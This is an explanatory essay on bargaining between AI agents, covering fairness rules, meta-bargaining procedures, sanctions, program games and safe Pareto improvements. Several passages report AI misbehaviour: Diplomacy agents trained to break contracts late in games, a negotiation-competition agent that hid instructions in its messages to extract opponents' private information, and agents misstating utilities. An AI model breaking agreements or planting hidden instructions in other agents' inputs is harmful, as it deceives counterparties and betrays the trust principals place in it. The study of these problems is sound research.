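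In the supply game, the manufacturer's egalitarian agent would accept the volume contract slightly less than half the time, which limits the retailer to just under 2. The retailer's utilitarian agent would accept the flexible contract slightly less than half the time, which limits the manufacturer to just under 1. If a coin toss decides which agent makes the proposal, the firms average about 1.5 and 0.75. This is better than a stand-off but worse than 2 and 1, because half the negotiations fail instead of a third.

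People already behave somewhat like this. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, experimental subjects dividing $10 almost always accept $5, and below that they are more likely to refuse the lower the offer is. They are far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. An agent should make the same distinction, because refusing a proposer that could not offer more does not deter low offers.

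The method extends to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a crash costs each of them 100, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 5, and both get 0 if both swerve. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each. If one driver instead vows to go straight, the other can swerve with probability 97%. The first driver then averages 1.85, less than the coin toss would have given. The second averages about −4, which is much better than crashing every time but worse than the −1 from always swerving. The extra loss comes from the 3% chance of a crash, so the method makes sense only if few opponents carry out their threats.

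Critics have questioned whether refusing at random would deter unfair offers. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one participant describes an ultimatum game over $10 against a rock with "$9" painted on it, which always demands $9. An agent that takes the best deal it can get accepts the remaining $1. An agent that refuses at random accepts slightly less than five times in nine, so the rock gets just under $5 on average. This agent loses about 44 cents per game compared with always accepting, and the rock's demand stays the same. The refusals make sense only if someone chooses whether to send a rock or a reasonable negotiator and considers the agent's policy when choosing.

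Another participant objects that while the responder hopes the proposer will adapt to its policy of refusing, the proposer can equally commit to a demand regardless of that policy and hope the responder will adapt. Neither seems more entitled to commit first. Random refusal limits what each side loses when both are stubborn, but it doesn't settle which should give way.

### A general version

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a procedure for any game with finitely many players and actions. Each player has a *fair set* of all the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The procedure considers only outcomes that are in every player's fair set. It picks one of these such that none of the others is better for every player. If several qualify, the choice is arbitrary.

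The fair sets might not overlap, so the procedure places three conditions on them. Whatever the others do, a player must have at least one response with which it would not feel exploited. A blend of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every fair set. The proof then narrows the overlap to the outcomes that are best for the first player, then to the best of those for the second player, and so on. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto-optimal within the overlap.

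Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and get

u1 = 2q − p and u2 = 2p − q

If each player refuses only outcomes in which the other does better, the first accepts only outcomes with p ≤ q and the second only those with q ≤ p. Both therefore accept every outcome with p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

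Now suppose each thinks it is entitled to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each then believes that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit that a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other fall 0.1 units further below 0.8. The best outcome in the overlap gives both players the same payoff u, where

u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

so u = 23/30, or about 0.77. Armstrong's approach would have given them 0.8 each. Most of what they lose compared with full cooperation comes from their incompatible claims, and the penalty accounts for little of it.

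The procedure doesn't protect players whose own standards are lax. If one player accepts as fair any outcome in which it cooperates, then any probability that the other player cooperates is acceptable and Pareto-optimal. The arbitrary choice among these outcomes could leave the unconditional cooperator with −1, less than the 0 it would get if both defected.

### When payoffs are uncertain

The worked examples, like the experiments, assume that each agent knows exactly what every deal is worth to the other. Without this knowledge, the amTFT algorithm can't calculate how an agent with a different welfare function would behave, so it can't distinguish a different idea of fairness from cheating.

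Random refusal needs less information. The responder only has to know the ratio between the proposer's gain from a fair deal and its gain from the deal it demands, so the units don't matter. But if the responder misjudges this ratio, the proposer may still gain more by making a low offer. Suppose the responder accepts an offer of 5 out of 12 with probability 84% because it thinks the proposer would gain 7. If keeping the extra unit also saves the proposer from missing a loan payment, its gain might really be 9. The low offer then earns it 7.56 on average, more than the 6 from a fair one. To prevent this, the responder would have to accept less than two-thirds of the time, even though most proposers might gain only 7. If it knew nothing about the proposer's gains, it would have to refuse every low offer.

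The effect of a penalty also depends on the alternatives outside the negotiation. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. The buyer loses nothing if it can get the other half from another seller at the same price. In a competitive market, a penalty that looks severe within one negotiation may therefore have no effect.

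In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Murthy and colleagues (2025) use a mediator that learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal, not how much the change is worth to it. They prove that, under certain conditions on the parties' preferences, repeated small adjustments converge to an outcome that no small change could improve for everyone. Relabelling a party's utilities does not affect this outcome, even when it would change the Nash solution. The method avoids one source of disagreement about fairness, but the parties must first accept the mediator and its procedure.

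Conflict can also arise because one side is unsure what the other has claimed. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a claimant who takes some share of a resource and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before deciding whether to contest it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though each knows the other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely when the responder's information is noisier. If the two meet repeatedly, the threat of conflict can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible when the responder's information is private. An agent that penalises unfair demands therefore has a reason to show its counterpart the evidence it acts on.

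### The choice of the fair point

Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asked how an agent should defend it. The defence works equally well for other definitions. If everyone else thinks (11, 13) is fair, the first program gets 10 instead of 11 if it insists on (12, 12). An unequal division can therefore be as stable as an equal one, once enough agents expect it.

The *ROSE value*, a proposal from 2022, tries to choose the point so that threats earn as little as possible. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest version, two parties can pay each other money. A coin toss gives one of them the initiative. That party acts first and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total. Let S1 be the most that the first party could keep in this way, S2 the most that the second party could keep, and M the largest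 total they could achieve together. The party without the initiative gets whatever remains of M. Averaged over the coin toss, the first party gets

(M + S1 − S2) / 2

Suppose the parties can either split a total of 1 equally or have the second party give everything to the first. The second party can get 0.5 by choosing the equal split, so the first party can keep at most 0.5 when it has the initiative. The second party can also keep at most 0.5 when it has the initiative, and the ROSE value is 0.5 for each.

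If the first party gains a weapon that reduces the second party's payoff by 0.5 whatever the second party does, and can use it without lowering its own payoff, the division doesn't change. Using the weapon lowers the total by as much as it lowers the second party's best-response payoff, so S1 stays at 0.5. In Nash's model of threats, the same weapon would raise the first party's share to 0.75.

The ROSE value is less robust against conditional threats. If the weapon fires unless the second party hands over everything, the second party's best response is worth 0. S1 rises to 1, and the first party gets (1 + 1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A weapon ten times as destructive would gain it nothing more, because the reward for a threat depends on what the threatener can extract. In Nash's model, the first party could use that weapon to demand 3, three times the sum they are dividing.

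When the parties cannot pay each other, the method uses the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate between their utilities. In the supply contract, it selects the fair coin toss, as the Nash rule does. Every ROSE outcome is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose any deal the loser would accept. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, and the parties may disagree about which to choose. Defenders suggest negotiating again over these outcomes. They expect each round to narrow the disagreement but haven't proved that it does. *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) sketches variants for cases where transfers lose value, but the ROSE value is still a proposal with several open problems.

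### More than two parties

Finding a common rule by chance soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents picks between two rules at random each round, they all match with probability 2/2ⁿ. Three agents lose 3 rounds on average before they match, and ten agents lose 511. A group may also have no common rule even if every pair in it does. For example, one agent might accept rules A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C.

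When several responders refuse at random and independently, they can punish a proposer too much. Suppose three parties divide 12, all think 4 each is fair, and one proposes to keep 6 and give the others 3 each. If each responder accepts with probability 2/3, the deal goes through only four times in nine and the proposer averages 2.7, although holding its average to 4 would be enough to deter it. The responders could each accept 82% of the time or share a single random draw, but both require coordination. If the proposer instead offers one responder 4 and the other 2, a refusal by the second also hurts the first, who made no unfair claim.

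*Cooperative Oracles* covers any number of players, but its definition of efficiency can stop ruling out bad outcomes when a player is added. A later instalment adds a spectator to the Prisoner's Dilemma who can't act but whose payoff is u3 = −u1 − u2. Any total gain for the two original players is now an equal loss for the spectator, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. The procedure could then select mutual defection, although both players who can act would prefer mutual cooperation. Avoiding this requires deciding whose preferences count.

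The first attempt to extend the ROSE value to several parties treated each possible coalition as a single player. It failed in a simple case where the residents of a house include a bomb that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The other residents gain far more than 1 from the house, so a coalition that includes the bomb has to keep it from exploding and absorb its loss. The bomb therefore adds −1 to almost any coalition it joins, and the calculation gave it nearly −1, less than the 0 it could get by exploding. The final version has the parties take the initiative one at a time and averages over all possible orders, which guarantees each party at least what it could secure alone. Ten parties have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice one would have to estimate the average from a sample.

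Groups can also threaten to leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the Nash solution to this case. From a set of axioms, they derive a rule that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get with no deal. Coalitional threats limit which divisions are acceptable but do not change this no-deal baseline. For example, two suppliers who could sell elsewhere together can reject a division that gives them less than they would earn that way.

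## Agreeing on a procedure and enforcing the result

Graded concessions and random refusals limit what an agent loses to a stubborn opponent, but they waste some of the gains from cooperation whenever two sides sincerely follow different fairness rules. The sides could avoid this waste by agreeing beforehand on a procedure that combines their rules into one outcome. They would then need a way to hold each other to the result.

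### Bargaining over the rule itself

Eric van Damme (1986) studied one such procedure in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each party names a fairness rule and claims the payoff it would get under that rule. The parties then strike out every agreement that would give either party more than it claimed, and apply the same two rules to the agreements that remain. They repeat these steps, and the claims may move closer together.

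In the earlier example, two parties divide a sum of 1. The first party's utility is its money x, and the second party's is √(1 − x). Suppose the first party names the Nash rule and the second names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

| Round | First party's claim | Second party's claim | What the second party's claim leaves for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.597 | 0.644 |
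| 3 | 0.667 | 0.587 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.582 | 0.661 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.667 |

After the first round, the first party can get at most 0.667 and the second at most 0.618. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both the same fraction of these new maximums, about 97%, so the second party's claim drops to 0.597. Each further round lowers the second party's maximum, and therefore its claim. The Nash answer stays the same, because removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't affect it.

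The second party therefore gains nothing by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule when the first party names the Nash rule. If both had named the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the first party could have raised its share from 0.618 to 0.667 by switching to Nash. Van Damme proved more generally that when both parties name the Nash rule, neither can gain by naming a different one, and that no other admissible rule has this property in every bargaining problem.

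The theorem counts a rule as admissible only if it is Pareto-optimal, symmetric, scale-invariant and *risk-sensitive*, which means that a party does no worse when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Anyone who thinks it unfair to penalise caution has therefore been overruled before the procedure begins. Scale invariance excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, so the theorem doesn't cover the dispute between the retailer's agent and the manufacturer's agent.

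The procedure would not help those two agents anyway. In the supply contract, the utilitarian agent claims 4 for the retailer and the egalitarian agent claims 2 for the manufacturer. Striking out larger payoffs removes nothing, so both agents make the same claims in every later round. Agents using any two different rules that ignore irrelevant alternatives will also keep repeating their claims if those claims conflict. Van Damme's conditions avoid the problem because Nash's is the only rule that meets them and also ignores irrelevant alternatives.

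The procedure can also waste money. Suppose the parties swap rules, so that the first names Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second names Nash. The first claims 0.618 of the money, and the second claims a utility of 0.577, which requires a third of it. Both get what they claimed, and about 5% of the money goes to nobody. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the procedure can produce outcomes off the Pareto frontier and proposes a modified version that reaches the same conclusion about the Nash rule.

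### Different procedures favour different rules

Later work weakens van Damme's theorem as a reason to prefer the Nash rule. The economist Youngsub Chun changed the procedure so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule became the only one that parties could always name without regret. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repaired some defects of Chun's version and kept its result. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* changed Chun's procedure in another way, which made the egalitarian rule the only one that was an equilibrium in every problem. However, *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) supports the Nash rule with a procedure that admits every bargaining rule and any number of players.

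Some procedures raise the disagreement point instead of striking out agreements. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure that raises it in steps until it reaches the Pareto frontier. One way to do this is to guarantee each party, at every step, the smaller of the two payoffs that the rival rules would give it. In the divided sum, the utilitarian rule gives utilities of 0.75 and 0.5, and the egalitarian rule gives 0.618 to both, so the first step guarantees the parties 0.618 and 0.5. Equal gains from this new disagreement point give the first party 0.682, then 0.715 after another step, and eventually 0.75. The process ends at the utilitarian outcome no matter which party proposed it, because that outcome doesn't depend on the disagreement point, while the egalitarian outcome changes with it.

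Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) propose another procedure, based on concessions, in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*. It yields the Nash solution when the parties hold two egalitarian standards that mirror each other.

A party that can predict these results will argue for the procedure that favours its rule. In the divided sum, the first party would want van Damme's version, which gives it 0.667. The second would want Chun's if it led to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, which gives the first party 0.618. They would then disagree about procedures as much as they did about the rules. Torges calls this regress "incompatibility problems all the way down" in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. The formal framework of Stastny and colleagues allows for the same possibility, since agents can also disagree about the higher-order norms that govern how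 an agent moves between ordinary norms.

Private information makes it harder still to choose a procedure. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (2024) models two parties who bargain over the procedure when neither knows the other's type. Each party's beliefs about the other change when the other proposes or refuses a procedure, so both must consider how the talks would continue after a refusal. For example, a retailer that insists on a procedure with short deadlines may reveal that it needs a deal soon.

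People stop this regress with customs, a coin toss or deference to an authority, and Torges thinks many agents might reason their way to axioms that both sides could accept. But training may not produce such agents, and it may already have fixed an agent's preferences among bargaining rules.

### Agreement between developers

Developers could settle the question before their agents meet. Torges, who is mainly concerned with future systems powerful enough to fight wars, argues that developers are better placed to do this than the systems themselves, partly because developers know less about who would benefit.

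Suppose two developers must choose a common standard for agents that negotiate supply contracts, and that their clients' utilities are comparable. If both adopt the utilitarian rule, each retailer gets a utility of 4 and each manufacturer gets 1. If both adopt the egalitarian rule, every client gets 2. If each developer expects half of its clients to be retailers, both prefer the utilitarian rule, because it gives their clients an average of 2.5. But if one learns that 80% of its clients are retailers and the other learns that 80% of its clients are manufacturers, those averages become 3.4 and 1.6, and the second developer now prefers the egalitarian rule. The developers disagree whenever only one of them has more than a third of its clients in retail.

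Developers have a reason to agree on a procedure early, while they don't yet know their clients' roles. They will probably find out soon, since a developer can count its customers as soon as it has some.

Torges also draws on the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators who know the Pareto frontier try to push each other along it, while those who don't know it have a reason to explore together. The second group may settle for less than they could have had but are less likely to reach a stalemate.

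It is less clear what the developers would write into a standard. A trained network may contain its fairness rule only implicitly, so developers can't simply insert an agreed one. Torges suggests agreeing instead on features of training, such as the rewards, the learning environment and the range of policies an agent may learn. Developers could also share a bargaining module, if their systems are modular, or build a single system together.

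Shared training features would not guarantee compatible agents. Torges notes that random differences at the start of training can lead to incompatible rules, much as happened with LOLA agents from separate training runs. A standard would therefore have to include tests between separately trained agents.

Torges cites research on people to show how upbringing shapes bargaining. In the ultimatum game, Western university students usually offer an average of 42% to 48% of the total, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found that they cooperated less than people from the same culture did, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

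The developers' incentives depend on timing. Torges models their choice as a game with the same structure as the supply contract, in which both want a common standard but prefer different ones:

- If one developer is clearly ahead, it picks a standard and the others gain nothing by choosing a different one.
- In a close race, each commits to a design before seeing the other's, and they may choose incompatible standards.
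- If they release new versions repeatedly, each can hold out in the hope that the other will switch.

Holding out can be worthwhile even though it means losing trade. Suppose the two firms' agents can trade monthly for a year, and the manufacturer's developer refuses the volume contract until the retailer's developer switches standards. The manufacturer loses 1 for every month without a deal and gains 1 for every month afterwards. If the other side is sure to give way within six months, the manufacturer doesn't lose by waiting. The same is true of the retailer, which loses 2 a month while waiting and gains 2 a month afterwards.

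Torges argues that once the developers have chosen a standard, they don't need to monitor each other, because a developer that departs from it only causes failed deals. This is correct if the standard specifies a contract. But a standard that specifies a rule would need audits, because a developer could obey the rule and still cheat by having its agent misstate its client's utilities. A standard that requires agents to choose between contracts at random would also need audits, because a developer could secretly bias the choice.

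Compatibility could also arise without anyone planning it. Developers may adjust their agents after seeing them fail, or many may buy the same third-party negotiating module because it performs well. Commercial agents that make many small deals would give developers plenty of chances to learn from failure. Torges's argument is more worrying for rare negotiations with very high stakes, where developers might not get another chance after the first failure.

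### A neutral arbiter

Two sides that can't agree on a rule might still accept a neutral arbiter, a person or program that applies a published rule to the limits each side reports. If the retailer reports that it would pay up to 60 and the manufacturer reports a cost of 40, the arbiter might set the price at 50. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) treats the Nash and egalitarian rules as such automatic methods, which take the parties' utilities and an existing division and return a settlement. Agents can accept the rule without considering it fair, as long as they prefer its result to the alternative.

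That condition becomes harder to meet as the agents get better at bargaining. Without bargaining, the random equilibrium of the supply game gives the retailer 4/3 and the manufacturer 2/3, so both firms would accept an arbiter that imposed either contract. If the agents can use Zeuthen's concession rule, their random equilibrium gives the firms 2.67 and 1.33. A retailer that expects this will refuse an egalitarian arbiter, which would award it 2, and a manufacturer will refuse a utilitarian one, which would award it 1. Both will accept only an arbiter that tosses a coin between the contracts, which gives them averages of 3 and 1.5.

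The arbiter also depends on what the parties report, and both have a reason to misstate their limits. One response is to design a game in which the parties' choices reveal what the arbiter needs to know. *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* (Vartiainen, 2006) shows that this can leave many outcomes open when the parties share a cake and the arbiter requires the game's equilibria to match the outcomes its rule approves. The narrowest rule that is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and enforceable in this way approves every efficient outcome that gives each party at least half of its best possible utility. In the divided sum, it approves any share from 0.5 to 0.75 for the first party. That range includes the equal split of money, the division chosen by both the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the Nash division and the utilitarian division.

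An arbiter can single out one agreement by assuming more about how the parties play. In *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) assume, as Rubinstein did for alternating offers, that each player's strategy must make sense at every point in the game. Their procedure is a series of choices between two outcomes. It leads to the division in which the worst-off party does as well as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. They note that others had already designed procedures for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. An arbiter can therefore choose a procedure to suit almost any rule, but the parties must still agree on which arbiter to appoint.

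*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) tries to avoid comparing the parties' utilities. In its example, two Roman consuls must agree on a common policy or face a random default. Each consul scores a policy by the probability that the default would be worse for him, so both scores have the same unit. If the default in the divided sum were equally likely to be any split, giving the first party a share x would score x for that party and 1 − x for the second. Equal scores would then require an equal split. But a different lottery over defaults would give a different result, so the parties could disagree about the lottery instead.

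### Sanctions for broken agreements

An agreement or award has no value if a party can profit by breaking it. The supply game leaves this problem out. Suppose instead that the firms trade every month under the volume contract, and the manufacturer can make a one-time gain of 3 by shipping inferior bicycles. The retailer responds by ending all trade, so the manufacturer loses 1 for every month that remains. With ten months left, the manufacturer would lose 10 by cheating, so it ships good bicycles, but with two months left it would lose only 2, so it cheats. The retailer also loses 4 a month by imposing this sanction.

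János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Players make alliances and joint plans, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) summarises the work.

The agents could make contracts restricting what two players might do on the next turn, using one of two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, a contract took effect if both players proposed it. Under Propose-Choose, players first proposed contracts and then chose among those proposed, and a contract took effect only if both players chose it. To judge a contract, an agent simulated how the game might continue with and without it, and looked for deals with a high Nash product. Agents that could negotiate outperformed those that could not.

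The team then introduced agents that broke contracts. Simple Deviators moved as if they had never agreed to anything. Conditional Deviators chose the best move on the assumption that their partners would keep the contract, and they gained a large advantage over honest negotiators.

Two kinds of agent defended themselves against players that broke contracts. Binary Negotiators stopped dealing with the cheaters, while Sanctioning Agents went further and chose moves that reduced the cheaters' prospects. Both defences shrank the advantage from cheating, and sanctions were more effective. Nature Asia describes the reduction as dramatic, even though conditions at the start favoured cheating.

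An agent can also learn when sanctions are weak. The team trained Learned Deviators against Sanctioning Agents over many games. The Learned Deviators broke contracts only occasionally, usually late in the game, when the gain was large and the victim had little chance to retaliate. They still kept more than 99.7% of their contracts and came out slightly ahead. The manufacturer that waits until the last two months follows the same logic. Bachrach and Kramár also warn that agents may stop sanctioning if it hurts their own results too much, and suggest repeated play or a reputation system might be needed.

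The study is good evidence that sanctions can support honesty among agents that agree on what counts as a violation. Its agents made explicit contracts, could see whether a partner's move complied, and used the same standard for choosing deals. Agents with different ideas of fairness would have trouble agreeing on a contract in the first place, and sanctions would add to the conflict if agents mistook honest disagreement for cheating, as in the bargaining Coin Game.

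Later work on Diplomacy moved from formal contracts to ordinary language, which leaves more room for dispute about what a player promised. Meta's Cicero exchanged written messages with human players. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 player-hours, and annotated the messages to separate tactics from the rest of the conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but its communication was weaker than its strategy. An agent's winning record is therefore poor evidence that it can make agreements and keep them.

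### Negotiating norms and signed instructions

Developers of commercial agents have begun to consider such rules. On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit's account of the report, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent clients in negotiations while respecting fair outcomes. A person familiar with the work said the company was exploring "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic declined to comment, so the evidence comes only from unnamed sources, and the plans may change.

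The same person said the company was weighing two questions: how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of other AI systems without becoming paranoid. Wariness has some basis, since Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes a negotiation competition in which one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages to make opponents reveal private information. But an agent that suspects every unfamiliar demand will mistake honest disagreement for an attack.

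IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则* reports that, according to a second source, Anthropic had explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* likens the document to a power of attorney. Clubic compares it to a mandate under French law, in which a representative may not exceed the authority the client granted, but notes that an AI agent isn't a legal person. When Anthropic published Project Deal in April, it said that no policy or legal framework yet existed for AI models that transact for people. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of whether responsibility for an agent's deal would fall on the organisation that deployed it, the AI provider or the person who wrote its instructions.

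A signed mandate could show a counterpart that the agent has the authority to make a deal and help a court decide whether the agent had exceeded its instructions. It would do little to establish what is fair, and its effect on bargaining depends on who can read it. If the manufacturer's agent sees that the retailer's agent can pay up to 60, it will ask for 60. If the mandate understates the retailer's limit as 45 and the retailer's agent can't exceed that figure, the signature makes the bluff more credible. A sensible mandate would disclose the agent's authority and the rules it follows but keep its limits private.

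Realtid also reports that in September, Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with regulated human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client and pass licensing examinations. The researchers suggested that AI agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Such duties protect clients from their own agents, but an additional rule would be needed to protect the other side.

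### Rules outside the agents

Shared rules depend less on an agent's values than an internal norm does, provided that someone can enforce them. Suppose a marketplace requires the manufacturer to deposit 4 before each delivery and keeps the deposit if the bicycles are inferior. A manufacturer that cheats gains 3 but loses the deposit of 4, so even a selfish one delivers good bicycles in the final month. The retailer doesn't have to stop trading to punish the manufacturer. In the Diplomacy study, by contrast, cooperation depended on agents willing to punish others themselves.

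Developers can also apply an outside rule to agents with very different designs and revise it without retraining any of them. But each agent must recognise which rule applies, report facts to the marketplace and accept decisions that go against its principal. An agent with no regard for the rule's purpose may look for ways around it, such as shipping bicycles that pass the inspection but fail a month later. An internal norm against cheating would make an agent less likely to exploit such loopholes, which matters more as agents become better at finding them.

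The marketplace can keep the deposit only because both firms accept its authority. Torges compares a future stand-off between AI systems to the Cold War, when no court had authority over the two powers. Systems in that position could use a shared procedure to find an agreement, but they would have to enforce it themselves.

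## Commitments that make failed bargaining less costly

AI systems with no court or marketplace to enforce their agreements may still be able to bind themselves. A program can show its code to the other side, which can check what the program will do before acting. This makes some kinds of cooperation possible, but it also lets each side lock itself into a demand that the other won't accept. One group of proposals tries to reduce the damage when demands clash, without changing the demands themselves.

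### Programs that read each other's code

In a *program game* version of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. The program is a *conditional commitment* because its move can depend on what the other player has committed to.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest successful program CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and if one switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that does the same thing with different code, so developers who haven't coordinated would gain nothing from it.

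A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. If both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. FairBot avoids this problem by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, it looks as if they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate:

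1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Each would then cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The programs' logic can therefore prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. P therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

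A real program can check proofs only up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. A refined version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

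These programs would not help with the supply contract, because "cooperate if the other side does" doesn't determine whether to name the volume contract or the flexible one.

### Two demands for 60%

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes how commitments can make a bargaining problem worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published the agenda in April 2026. In one example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment.

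Suppose the resource is worth 100 and each side demands either 60 or 40. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remainder and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing. A system that estimates a 10% chance of the other demanding 60 can expect an average of 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40. If both systems make this estimate, both commit to 60 and get nothing.

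A system could promise to back down if it finds that the other's demand is incompatible with its own. DiGiovanni notes that this may not help, because an opponent that knows about the promise can safely demand 60. Each side therefore has a reason to make its commitment irrevocable. For this reason, Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not assume that the systems' commitments will form an equilibrium.

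### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In the example, the two sides could agree that incompatible demands will lead to a milder conflict that leaves each with 20.

| Demands (first side, second side) | Original payoffs | Payoffs with a milder clash |
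|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 40, 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If both sides make the same demands as before, making a clash milder can't leave either worse off. They don't have to agree on who deserves 60 or how likely a clash is. If each side sees a 10% chance of the other demanding 60, both would reject an advance offer to split the resource equally, because each expects to average 54 by demanding 60, which is more than an equal split would give. With the milder clash, each expects 56.

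The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), which announces a talk by Nathaniel Sauerberg, gives uncertainty about how a negotiation would go by default as the main reason for the approach. The parties may not know the default outcome, and each may hide its real expectations to gain an advantage, so they can't easily tell whether a particular settlement would benefit both.

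As one form of the milder clash, DiGiovanni suggests that the systems could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a partial historical precedent.

### Why the demands have to stay the same

The demands may not stay the same once a clash becomes cheaper. In the original game, demanding 60 pays only if the chance of the other side doing so is below 20%. If a clash leaves each side with 20, the threshold rises to one third. In the symmetrical equilibrium of each game, both sides demand 60 with exactly the threshold probability:

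| | Chance that each side demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| Milder clash, same demands | 20% | 4% | 48.8 |
| Milder clash, demands adjust | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |

If the agents change their demands because conflict has become less harmful, both end up worse off than before. A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to reduce the harm from conflict while the agents keep bargaining as if that harm were unchanged.

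Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework does this through delegation. Two principals have agents that will play a game for them, but they don't know how the agents will play. The principals can give the agents a different game, with different actions and payoffs. In the example, both principals could instruct their agents to treat the milder clash as worth 0. The agents would then face the original payoffs. Assuming they play games with the same structure in the same way, they would make the original demands, but each principal would get 20 from any clash.

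A principal could also raise its demands before the agents start bargaining, because it knows that a clash will be mild. Other parties will refuse to take part if they expect this. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure them:

- *Participation independence*: an agent's demands are the same as if the other side had not joined the scheme.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent's demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

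An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse, it violates foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled whether foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, is necessary. It would be hard to enforce, since a company that expects its future agents to be protected may take bigger risks for years before any negotiation starts.

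### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats target something harmless. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the proposal to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

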